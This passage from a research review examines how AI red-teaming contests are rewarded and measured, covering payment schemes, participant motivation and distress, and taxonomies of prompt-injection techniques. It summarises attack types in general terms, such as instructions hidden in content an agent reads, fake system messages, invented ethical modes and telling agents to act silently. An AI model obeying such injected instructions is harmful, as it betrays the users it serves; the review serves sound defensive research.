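These experiments mostly involved short tasks and mainly measured what people did after the rewards stopped. They are therefore a poor guide to effort during a paid contest, when the money is still available. They may be more relevant to the months between contests, when an organiser hopes people will keep practising for points. Gray Swan's Dangerous Reasoning contest had an unpaid week, but it came before the paid waves. An unpaid week at the end would be a better test, especially if the organiser could compare people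 who had just competed for money with similar people who had not.

Very small payments may also reduce effort while they are on offer. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students a 50-question test. Unpaid students answered about 28 questions correctly. Students paid a few cents per correct answer got about 23 right, and those paid ten times as much got about 35. One interpretation is that a tiny payment makes people see a challenge as badly paid work. The agent challenge averaged about 29 attempts per break, so a break worth $1 paid about 3 cents per attempt. Participants also had larger prizes, rank and job interviews to aim for, so the student result may not apply to them. Still, an organiser with little money might do better to offer a few visible awards than a tiny fee for every break.

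People also need to believe that trying harder will help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues on Amazon's crowdworking platform, in which bonuses improved work when people thought the task rewarded effort. A large bounty may attract little effort if participants believe the target behaviour is impossible to elicit.

### How people game a score

A student contest on social-media manipulation shows how quickly people can adapt to a scoring rule, although it did not involve attacks on AI models. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes how 108 teams from 18 Australian universities spent four weeks trying to influence a fictional election. Each team could run up to 40 bots on a simulated social network with 4,000 AI-controlled citizens.

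Teams earned a "story score" when citizens changed their opinions or voting intentions, and an "engagement score" when their posts received likes and reposts. The organisers wanted sustained persuasion, but the teams' bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything posted on the network, or around 65,000 per team.

Vassar and colleagues say that most teams put volume ahead of subtle influence because the rules rewarded engagement. The direct evidence that teams changed their plans is weaker, since only seven of the 44 strategy descriptions collected after the contest explicitly mentioned a switch to spamming. Of the 42 plans described beforehand, 11 already involved maximising engagement and visibility, so some students had intended to flood the network from the start.

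The story score probably rewarded volume too, although Vassar and colleagues blame the engagement score for the spam. When a citizen changed their mind, every team whose posts they had recently read received credit, whether or not those posts had influenced them. Posting constantly would have made a team more likely to receive that credit, so removing the engagement score might not have stopped the spam.

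Vassar and colleagues suggest giving more credit for lasting changes of opinion and less for each additional post. A red-teaming organiser could similarly pay less each time a participant reuses a technique. If the first break with a technique earned $10, the second $5, the third $2.50 and so on, even 100 breaks would earn less than $20 in total. After three or four breaks, looking for a new technique would usually pay better.

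Participants could get around such a rule with a second account. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines public contests to improve computer programs, where anyone can take part under any number of identities. Each improvement becomes public at once, so people can also copy the leading entry, improve it slightly and claim a winner-take-all prize. Gray Swan's ban on sharing prevents most of this copying, but its 2025 rules still gave people a reason to register twice, because they could use a second account to claim credit for the same attacks again and perhaps win a $100 newcomer prize. How fairly Gray Swan pays participants therefore depends partly on how well it can enforce its one-account limit.

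Penalising failure discourages spam, but it also makes people less willing to try an unfamiliar technique that will probably fail. The mobile industry association GSMA did not deduct points for failed attempts in its red-teaming contest, but GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* says that a high success rate improved a participant's chance of ranking higher. If two people complete the same ten tasks, one in 20 attempts and the other in 100, their success rates are 50% and 10%, so the first person ranks higher if success rate breaks the tie.

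### The case for paying per break

Paying for each break gives participants a simple goal, and they can often find out within seconds from an automated judge whether they have met it. Large numbers of breaks also help the organiser compare models and measure how reliably an attack works.

Automated judging is close to essential for large challenges. If a person needed two minutes to judge each of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's 67,634 submissions, the work would take about 2,250 hours, or more than a year for one full-time judge. With an automated judge, people need to review only appeals and a sample of the other verdicts. But participants will learn what the automated judge accepts, so they can win prizes by exploiting any mistake it makes repeatedly.

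A fixed fee per break can overrun the budget. At $5 per break, the Arena would have cost about $43,000, close to its actual prize pool of $40,000. The agent challenge would have cost more than $310,000, almost twice its pool. A shared pool fixes the total, but participants don't know what a break is worth until they see how many others have succeeded.

A flat fee can pull participants strongly towards easy targets. In the agent challenge, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks sent directly in the chat. If both kinds of session took the same time, the hidden attacks would have earned nearly five times as much per hour. An organiser mainly interested in hidden attacks might welcome that incentive.

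Many of the breaks may also be of little extra use to the organiser. The agent challenge's researchers built a test set from up to five good attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. They kept 4,700, about one in 13 of the breaks, though the rest still helped to measure success rates.

### The case for paying for variety

Research on automated attack tools gives organisers a practical reason to value variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers used two tools to attack a small AI model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tested the copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because they were hard to defend. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other on 11.

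The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful tricks. The test was small and involved no human participants, and the two collections may have differed in more than variety. But it shows that a developer can collect thousands more attacks and end up with a worse defence.

The same researchers built a system that gives an attack tool extra reward for using a new technique. Models trained with this system resisted standard attacks very well. But the researchers had also taught the models to check whether each action served the user's request, so the results can't be credited to the novelty reward alone.

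Better evidence shows that people respond to rewards for originality, though it comes from writing tasks. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 people writing product pitches. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those using an AI assistant, the originality bonus led to more varied writing and slightly lower quality. The increase in variety was statistically significant only in the larger trial.

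In the trials, people rewarded for originality competed for a limited number of bonuses, while everyone rewarded for quality could earn a bonus by meeting a standard. Competition may therefore explain some of the difference between the groups. The result is still relevant to red-teaming because many participants now use language models to write attacks, and those models may give them similar suggestions. In the pitch trial, people produced more varied work with little extra effort, mostly through their own editing.

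A red-teaming organiser could pay for each combination of technique and behaviour. With 20 behaviours and 10 recognised techniques, there are 200 combinations, so paying $100 for each would cap the total at $20,000, regardless of the number of successful attacks. If only the first person to fill a combination were paid, people would race for the easy ones. The organiser could instead wait until the end and divide each $100 among everyone who filled that combination. If 50 people used role-play against the same behaviour, they would get $2 each, while the only person to fill another combination would get the full $100. However, participants would not know their earnings until the contest closed.

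Judging takes more work under this scheme because someone must decide which technique each attack used. Classifying the Arena's 8,648 breaks at five minutes each would take about 720 hours. Software could group near-copies so that a person needed to check only a few from each group, but a simple measure of wording would be easy to fool. One of the attack tools in the training experiment passed its variety check by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

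A list of recognised techniques also can't include one that nobody has thought of. An organiser who pays only for the 200 listed combinations gives participants no reason to look for others, so part of the money would have to go to attacks that don't fit any category. A human panel could award these prizes, as in Gray Swan's small DEF CON contest, which promised to reward creativity and persistence over being first. A panel works for four prizes of $250 but becomes expensive when thousands of people submit attacks they consider original.

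Participants could do some of the sorting themselves. *SoK* (2026) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers based points on how much developer time each result would save or waste. Correctly linking related results earned up to seven points, and incorrect links were penalised. A red-teaming contest could likewise give a small bonus to participants who correctly identify their technique and which of their earlier attacks it resembles. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be small, because participants with the most unusual attacks would find them hardest to classify.

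## What participants say keeps them going

Prize money explains only part of the effort in red-teaming contests. In interviews, people who attack AI models mostly mention curiosity and fun as their reasons. But researchers have mainly interviewed active attackers, and much less is known about people who quit or never started.

### Curiosity, fun and an audience

The most detailed interviews are in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). The researchers spoke to 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first contacted the people most active in online discussions about breaking language models, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professional red-teamers, academics, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

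The video interviews averaged 57 minutes, and the researchers asked people to demonstrate an attack on a shared screen. They analysed the recordings using grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. One interviewee helped label the transcripts, which added inside knowledge but made the analysis less independent. The method is good for identifying motives, but not for measuring how common they are. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid exact counts and use "most" for more than 14 people and "many" for seven to 13.

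Most of the interviewees attacked models mainly because they enjoyed it, and did so in their own time. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could take up an hour or two without any plan. Failed attacks could also be fun. Another interviewee never got the fight scene they wanted from a model, but enjoyed the absurd story it wrote instead.

Many were also worried about harm, and some wanted the public to see how easily safeguards could fail. But several doubted that offensive language, which had attracted the most media attention, was the most serious problem. They more often mentioned misinformation and automated hacking. Participants like these might not test behaviours they consider trivial, even if the organiser needs those behaviours tested.

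Some people had professional reasons, such as keeping up with their field or hoping to get hired. Many mentioned social credit, and one had written a post that reached about 100,000 people. An interviewee with a background in improvised comedy saw publishing the results and replying to comments as part of playing.

These motives may not carry over to a contest. The interviewees borrowed freely from each other and showed off what they found, but Gray Swan bans participants from sharing successful attacks during a contest, so they can get recognition only through the leaderboard until it ends. Success was also easier in 2022, and people who enjoy attacking weak models may lose interest when most of their attempts fail. One professional could not recall a model that their team had failed to break, while only 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

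Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Their accounts help explain why someone starts and stays for an evening, but are weaker evidence of why anyone would return every day for three weeks. The hobbyists also weren't competing for prizes, so the interviews can't show whether fun matters more than money when both are available.

### Two participants' accounts

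The winner of the best single submission prize at Generative Red Team 2, the 2024 DEF CON contest, came mainly to learn. In a first-person account for CSET, they describe earning a first bounty with an attack that switched between languages. The next day the organisers began requiring submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages. This ruled out the winner's first approach and left a known weakness of the model outside the contest.

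The organisers had also added a harder tier, which confused the winner until an organiser explained it. The winner then wrote eight prompts that reliably drew false legal information from the model. They were tempted to write more but submitted what they had because the model replied slowly. A judge commented that the work had great potential and needed 20 different prompts to qualify for a larger bounty. The winner's motivation for returning to write 12 more was "both monetary and interpersonal". The comment had offered encouragement, a clear target and the prospect of more money, so the winner could not easily say which mattered most.

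*Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a regional Forbes edition's version of an article about Gray Swan, profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. Bettridge entered more than 1,000 of the platform's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, which is less than $10 per challenge. These challenges must be individual tasks, since Gray Swan has run far fewer than 1,000 contests.

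Bettridge began for fun and sometimes laughed when a model failed. As AI spread, he became more concerned about people using it to cause harm. A single survey might have recorded only one of these motives, depending on whether he took it at sign-up or a year later. Neither account shows how common such motives are. One person won the top prize, and the other appeared in an article about Gray Swan's fundraising, which was unlikely to feature a disappointed participant.

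### Effort, frustration and distress

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how demanding red-teaming can be. Their participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face prejudice about their education. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice.

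The researchers selected 20 of the 117 people who expressed interest, after excluding seven whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, which included training, surveys and an interview. Participants made 82 attempts, in conversations averaging 6.7 exchanges, and judged 52 of them successful.

Afterwards, they completed a version of the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, rating the task's mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration from 1 to 10. Effort averaged 8.40, mental demand 7.00 and frustration 5.75, though individual answers varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude from these scores that the task was emotionally taxing, but the frustration score alone is weak support for that because it is barely above the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

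Their before-and-after surveys are more convincing. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and participants became more conscious of prejudice against their group and thought less well of the group. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Those who reported more frustration tended to have a larger rise in negative feelings. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, whose reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might not turn out well. One person stopped ten minutes early.

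Even so, 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. They described pride in their skill, curiosity about what the models would produce and satisfaction at helping protect others like them. Several had learned how easily a chatbot could be made to produce prejudiced responses. Some felt both hurt and proud, because a successful attack meant they had made the model insult them. When an attack failed, some found the model's refusal comforting.

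Early success also seemed to matter. Many participants struggled at first, then became more skilful and inventive after getting their first harmful reply from the model. Only one failed every time, and that person described shame at repeatedly drawing on their own experiences of discrimination to provoke the model. In a contest with the Arena's 3.2% success rate, someone who made four attempts would have a 12% chance of at least one success. Frustration could be much higher in such a contest, although an attempt in the Arena usually took less work than one of these conversations.

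A moderated session also protects people in ways that a month-long online contest usually does not. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants could stop at any time with full pay. After the task, they had a break with a guided breathing exercise, then an interview and a debriefing. An online participant may be working alone late at night, for a prize that depends on continuing. Wanting more time after 45 minutes is also poor evidence that someone would still be enthusiastic on day 20. The study had no follow-up or comparison group, so it can't show how long participants' distress lasted or how much of it came from attacking models rather than from reading insults about their own group.

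Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that producing harmful content may affect people differently from viewing it, because red-teamers have to play the part of someone who wants it. They cite reports of guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers. In an experiment they also cite, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real. The signs were weaker when participants communicated only by text, as most red-teamers do. By contrast, the crowdworkers who attacked an early Anthropic model felt positive about the task. Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on comparisons with soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and content moderators, so they give good reason to expect some harm but don't estimate how often it occurs.

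The clearest reports of people leaving because of disturbing content come from workplaces. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, mostly at companies and universities. Some found repetitively labelling harmful material exhausting, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that male colleagues who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or left. Managers then gave more of it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This account of why the men left is secondhand, as Ren and colleagues don't report interviewing them.

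Contest participants can leave more easily than employees, and many never see disturbing material. Tricking an agent into hiding an email, for example, may be tedious but is unlikely to distress them. Where the behaviours are disturbing, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and crowdsourced testers get only the support that organisers choose to provide.

### Why some people decline

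In March 2025, the research group Palisade and the security company Hack The Box ran a 48-hour hacking contest in which AI systems competed against human teams. The AI teams were building agents to solve security puzzles, not red-teaming AI models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Palisade invited nine startups working on AI for hacking, expecting them to welcome the publicity, but none accepted and most did not reply.

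| Group | Invited | Accepted | Came forward uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The organisers, Petrov and Volkov, guess that the startups served particular clients and had no need to prove themselves in public, or already had credibility from sources such as bug-bounty rankings. The startups might equally have feared a poor public result or missed the email. Four newcomers volunteered and two invitees accepted, so an open call may have been a better way to find interested people than choosing those who seemed likely to benefit.

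Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest to a larger one the following week, but only one outside team entered. About two-thirds of the tasks in the larger contest required an agent to interact with other machines, a requirement deliberately left out of the first contest, so the extra work may have put teams off.

Some people decline to take part because a contest no longer offers what they came for. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) draws on three interviews about traditional security contests. One interviewee, who designs contest tasks, said that senior players had told organisers they would not compete unless AI was banned. Another had planned to learn cryptography but saw little need after finding that a language model could do the work. AI red-teaming contests could face the same problem if participants who enjoy devising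 attacks have to compete with people who paste in model-written ones.

Refusals can distort interview studies too. Inie and colleagues approached 12 people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. The researchers suggest they found so few women because women might be less interested in tinkering with technology, but that is unlikely to explain the eight refusals, since those people were already attacking models.

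### Checking what people say

Suppose that 100 people are still active in the last week of a contest, and 80 of them say they attack models for fun. If 240 of the 300 people who left would have said the same, fun was equally common in both groups and can't explain why some people stayed and others left.

Organisers often make this problem worse by keeping in touch mainly with successful participants. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US online exercise with 457 registrants. The organisers chose the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. That is a sensible way to find skilled testers, but interviewing only that team about motivation would miss more than 90% of the people who signed up.

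People may also be wrong about their own motives, or prefer to give a respectable one. Logs could help to test their answers:

| Stated motive | What the log should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Fun or curiosity | Activity continues during unpaid periods and after a prize is out of reach |
| Learning | The person tries new techniques while an old template still works |
| Status | Activity rises when a close rival overtakes them |
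| Money | The person moves to better-paid behaviours and slows down when the money runs out |
| Concern about harm | The person chooses serious behaviours over easier ones that pay the same |

A good exit survey would begin at sign-up, with the organiser asking people why they joined and whether their answers could be linked to their accounts. Anyone inactive for, say, five days would get a few short questions while they could still remember their last session. Registrants who never made an attempt would get them too, and people who stayed to the end would answer a matching set. The organiser would pay for replies whether or not the person returned, and would ask what happened in the last session before offering a list of possible reasons. The organiser could then compare the answers with the logs, since someone who said they became too busy might have left minutes after 40 failures in a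 row.

Low response rates would still be a problem. If 90 of the 300 people who left replied, and 18 blamed disturbing content, the true share among all 300 could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. The organiser could also use the log to check whether those who didn't reply had attempted similar behaviours and stopped at similar points to those who did.

No AI red-teaming contest seems to have published a survey of what keeps its participants going. The US exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe was connected to a pilot by NIST, the US standards agency. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that the pilot combined tester questionnaires with labelled conversations. However, NIST (2025) used the testers' perceptions to help assess the AI applications rather than to find out why testers stay or leave.

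The closest match is a study of a 24-hour university hacking contest, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). Tang, Janis and colleagues surveyed 41 of the 95 players before and after the event and recorded their 2,299 messages to an AI assistant. Many had planned to cooperate with the assistant, but under pressure they increasingly handed over whole tasks. They also blamed the assistant's mistakes for wasted time, though the logs often showed that players had given it poor instructions. In a separate test on the same tasks, the best AI agent working alone scored enough to place second among the human teams. Tang and colleagues did not ask why people stopped playing, but the mismatch between the players' accounts and the logs shows why an organiser should check participants' explanations against the log.

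## Measuring which attack types a contest has covered

A contest can cover behaviours well but techniques or harms poorly. An organiser may also want to know which user communities' concerns the participants have tested.

### Untouched, tested and broken

The two main waves of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena contained 37 behaviours. Dziemian and colleagues report that participants succeeded on all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 13 (35%) against Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the models could not process images, so participants could attack them on only 29 behaviours, and coverage for those models should be calculated out of 29.

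The 35% figure describes how well Claude Opus 4.5 held up, not how thoroughly participants tested it, because a behaviour they attacked without success was still tested. Suppose two contests each produce breaks on 13 of 37 behaviours. In the first, participants made 300 attempts on each of the other 24, and in the second they made none. Both contests have the same share of broken behaviours, but only the first gives the developer any reason for confidence about the remaining 24.

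Organisers should therefore count untouched, tested and broken behaviours separately, and report how hard people tried to break each one. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 324 per behaviour, and 0.5% of them succeeded. If every attempt on a behaviour had a 0.5% chance of success, 324 attempts would all fail about 20% of the time, and 20 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, so a behaviour that survived 20 attempts has barely been tested. Even 324 attempts may be weaker evidence than they seem, since many could be small variations on one failing attack.

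The Arena's list of 27 techniques came from the participants' own attempts, so the contest covers all of them by construction. The list can be used to identify techniques that were rare, but not ones that were missing. The Arena would cover little of a broad list of AI harms, however many attempts it attracted, because every behaviour involved hijacking an agent.

### Sorting attacks into a grid

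One way to find gaps is to start from a list that does not depend on the contest:

1. List the harms down the side of a grid and the techniques across the top.
2. Define each category clearly enough that two people would usually put the same attack in the same place.
3. Assign every attempt to one or more cells.
4. Count the attempts, participants and breaks in each cell, after crossing out combinations that the contest's rules make impossible.

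Human judgement enters mainly in the first two steps, when someone decides which differences between attacks matter.

Attacks can cover every row and column of a grid and still leave many of its cells empty. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated attacker rather than a contest, uses a grid of 9 risks by 12 strategies, or 108 cells. The system's first 500 successful attacks covered every risk and every strategy, but on one of the paper's two measures they filled only a little over 65 cells, leaving around 40 empty.

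Measured coverage also depends on the choice of categories. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections by how the text is built, ignoring where the attacker puts it and what it asks for. Its six classes depend on what the attack manipulates, such as the apparent source of the instruction, the reason to comply or the role the model is told to play. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) also considers the user's task and the system under attack. An instruction in plain view on a web page and the same instruction hidden in the page's code belong to one class in the first scheme but not in the second, because a person checking the page would see only one. The first scheme is more useful for learning which tricks work on a model, and the second for choosing defences.

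Chang and colleagues describe each attack with nine two-way distinctions:

- whether it comes from a trusted source
- whether it arrives in one piece or several
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person can read it without decoding
- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it tries to change the agent's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the user's topic
- whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content
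- whether it leaves the user's own task intact

Nine such distinctions allow 512 complete descriptions, too many for most test sets to cover, so Chang and colleagues check pairs of distinctions instead. For example, "hidden or visible" and "one piece or several" give four combinations, and a test set covers a combination if at least one attack has both properties. The nine distinctions form 36 pairs with four combinations each, for a total of 144.

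Across nine prompt-injection benchmarks, 19 of the 144 combinations of attack properties (13%) had no attack. Of the 36 combinations that join two of the less common properties, 15 were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108. A set of tests can therefore include hidden attacks and attacks split into several pieces, but no attack that is both.

Two of the nine benchmarks came from contests, and both show why the number of attacks is a poor guide to coverage. LLMail-Inject supplied 208,095 different texts, but Chang and colleagues labelled the contest's four scenarios instead of the individual emails, so an email with an unusual property would not have counted. They used the 95 Arena attacks that the organisers had released, about 1% of the Arena's breaks. These are not a typical sample, because the organisers had picked attacks that broke one open model but failed against every closed model.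 Some of the 19 gaps may therefore reflect what researchers published or labelled rather than what people tried, which an organiser with the full log could check.

Other gaps follow from the rules. The Arena gave each participant one fixed place to put text and gave the agent only one turn to respond, so nobody could split an attack across several documents or build it up over a conversation, however long they tried.

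Filling a gap in coverage can reveal weaknesses that more tests of familiar attacks would miss. Chang and colleagues took 40 test cases on which a recent model had resisted every attack. They had a language model rewrite the cases so that each attack took effect only when a condition was met, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the agent's work. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded. The rewriting could alter the user's task as well as the attack, so the three properties may not explain all of the difference. But the model's perfect score on the original cases depended on which attacks they contained.

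### Grouping attacks by similarity

Clustering needs no list of categories in advance. An embedding model turns each attack into a row of numbers, so that attacks with similar meanings get similar rows. A program groups attacks whose rows are close together, and a person reads a sample from each group and names the group. People also decide how close the rows must be, how small a group can be, and what its members have in common.

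The main weakness of clustering attacks by embedding is that two texts can have similar meanings without using the same technique. A role-play about an invoice may end up closer to a fake system message about an invoice than to another role-play. Damianakis and Psounis tested how much this matters by comparing clusters with their own labels. When they instructed the embedding model to represent how an attack was built instead of what the attacker asked for, agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Without that instruction, it was clearly lower. Clusters can help people sort a large log, but the number of clusters can't be used as a count of the techniques in it.

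More data also tends to produce more clusters. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports 14 clusters of successful requests from one setting of an automated attacker and 24 from a more aggressive setting that succeeded more often. The additional clusters were mostly finer divisions, and the two settings covered a similar range of harms. A contest with 8,000 breaks will seem more varied than one with 500 for the same reason. A fairer comparison would count the types in a random sample of 500 breaks from the larger contest. *AutoPI* (2026) compares automated attackers at equal sample sizes to avoid this problem.

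Clustering is much better at finding near-copies. Dziemian and colleagues linked two successful attacks if their similarity score was above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and treated each connected chain of attacks as a cluster. They kept only clusters that worked on at least three behaviours, which left the five "universal" attacks below.

| Template, in general terms | Breaks | Behaviours | Models | Participants |
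|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the request in a simulated environment | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Presents priority rules with striking formatting | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent an invented ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless content and moves to an instruction | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four of the five clusters each came from a single participant. Without those four people, the contest would have lost only 98 of its 8,648 breaks but most of its widely reusable templates. Other participants might still have used the underlying techniques. The simulated environment, for example, is one way of presenting a request as fiction or a game, a technique that appeared in 9,263 attempts.

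An organiser should count how many participants found each type of attack, as well as the number of attacks. A type that 40 people found independently would probably turn up again in a repeat of the contest, while one that only a single person found might not. The number of types found by only one person also helps estimate how many types nobody found.

### Labels assigned by a language model

Reading 271,588 attempts by hand was out of the question for the Arena, so Dziemian and colleagues had language models do most of the labelling:

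1. A language model described each attack using up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. An embedding model and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups.
3. A language model read ten random descriptions from each group and wrote a name and summary for it.
4. A stronger model reduced the 1,000 summaries to a short list, which the researchers inspected and settled at 27 techniques.
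5. The 27 labels were then applied to every attempt, with an average of four labels each.

Clustering descriptions of attacks instead of the attacks themselves should make topic less of a problem, because a description of a fake system message need not mention the invoice. But the researchers looked at the list only after a model had condensed 1,000 groups, and the model could have merged a rare technique with a common one. Dziemian and colleagues describe a manual check of the list, but not of the labels on individual attempts.

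Participants used some attack types far more than others. About 51% of attempts claimed a legitimate reason for the harmful action, 44% told the agent to act silently, and 41% impersonated an authority or the user. The contest nearly always required concealment, so the 44% figure partly reflects the assigned task. Only 0.6% of attempts used other languages, and 0.4% used emotional manipulation.

A technique can therefore be on the list and still be almost untested. Participants made 1,550 attempts in other languages, or three or four for each of the Arena's 400 or so combinations of model and behaviour if spread evenly. Only 1.9% of these attempts succeeded, which may be why people gave up on the technique, but there were too few per combination to show which combinations it works on.

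Testing a technique on one kind of agent also does not show how it performs on another. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful techniques for each of the Arena's three kinds of agent, and only one technique appeared on more than one list. They also warned that one participant can distort a technique's success rate by trying it many times.

Chang and colleagues compared model-assigned labels with human ones on 1,049 cases. Newer models were generally better than an older, smaller one at deciding whether an attack concerned the user's topic. But part of the difficulty was that the answer can depend on how broadly "topic" is defined, which a better model can't settle until someone chooses a definition. For example, a request for a hotel and an attack that books a flight share a topic if the topic is "travel", but not if it is "hotels". The researchers counted them as different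 topics.

An organiser could have two people independently label the same few hundred attacks and then compare their labels with the model's. If the people often disagree with each other, the categories need to be improved. If they agree with each other but not with the model, the model's labelling needs to be improved.

Coverage results can also be circular if the same taxonomy is used to write attacks and to score them. *AutoPI* describes an attacker that writes its attacks from a taxonomy and is then scored on how much of that taxonomy it covers. To guard against circularity, *AutoPI* labels attacks from the finished text alone, ignoring what the attacker intended, and adds a measure of variety that uses no taxonomy. A contest would need similar checks if it gave participants a list of techniques and later reported how many they had used.

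### The effective number of types

Once attacks have labels, the simplest measure is the number of types that appear at least once. This treats a technique with 10,000 breaks and a technique with one break alike. The effective number of types takes their shares into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of attacks of a given type, and the sum runs over all types. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly items are spread across categories.

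If four techniques have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 0.25, and each of the others contributes about 0.23. The total is 0.94, so the effective number of techniques is exp(0.94), or about 2.6. This means the four techniques give as much variety as about 2.6 equally common ones. The effective number would be exactly 4 if all four had shares of 0.25, and about 1.2 if one had a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

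The Arena's published counts give an effective number of about 17.6 out of 27. That indicates a fairly even spread, but the calculation uses shares of labels, not attempts, and an average attempt has four labels. Techniques that usually appear together, such as impersonating an authority and claiming a good reason, add to the total as if people had used them separately.

The effective number also depends on how fine the categories are. In the first example, splitting the dominant technique into two labels with shares of 0.35 each would raise the effective number from 2.6 to about 4.2, although the attacks would be unchanged. Two contests are comparable on this measure only if they use the same list of categories and apply it in the same way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, which puts the score between 0 and 1, but the score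 still depends on where the categories separate one technique from another.

For attacks with several labels, *AutoPI* also compares each pair of attacks. If one attack uses role-play and urgency and another uses role-play and a fake message, they share one of the three techniques they use between them, so the distance between them is two-thirds. The average over all pairs is 0 if every attack uses the same techniques and 1 if no two attacks share any.

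None of these measures shows whether the variety came from many participants or only a few. One remedy is to calculate the effective number twice, first counting every break and then counting each participant only once per technique. If 700 of 1,000 breaks used role-play but most of those came from one person, role-play's share would fall sharply in the second calculation.

### Do different people find different harms?

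Adversarial Nibbler, an open contest on image generators, provides some of the best evidence on which attack types a contest has covered. Participants wrote prompts that seemed harmless but led to harmful images, for instance by describing something that looks like blood. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler* that the first round ran from July to October 2023 and received 1,518 submissions from 88 people. One person supplied 566 of them, about 37%. To keep that person's habits from dominating the analysis, the researchers used repeated random samples of 147 of that person's submissions.

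Participants labelled their own attacks from a short list, but in 56% of submissions they chose "no concrete attack" or "other". The researchers read the participants' written explanations and found two types of attack that were not on the list, so a grid based only on that list would not have shown them. One was word play, such as negations that the models ignored. The other exploited the models' poor knowledge of particular religions, cultures and histories.

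People also disagreed about which harms the contest had found. Five professional raters judged each submission.

| Harm | Marked by the participant | Marked by at least one rater | Marked by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit images | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic images | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

Participants labelled more than a quarter of submissions as concerning stereotypes, but a majority vote among raters put almost none in that category. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences shape what they recognise as a stereotype, and note that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A majority vote among similar raters could therefore discard harms that a wider crowd was meant to find.

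Website statistics suggest that over 70% of the first round's participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organisers ran the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, with communities in sub-Saharan Africa. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the second round's 111 participants came from the region, representing 14 countries, and that they contributed about 3,000 examples.

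Participants' prompts included local slang and mixtures of English and African languages, although only 127 of 3,716 prompts (about 3%) used African languages. Some participants objected to an image of a cat's eye because cats are locally associated with witchcraft, though a reviewer elsewhere would probably have called the image safe.

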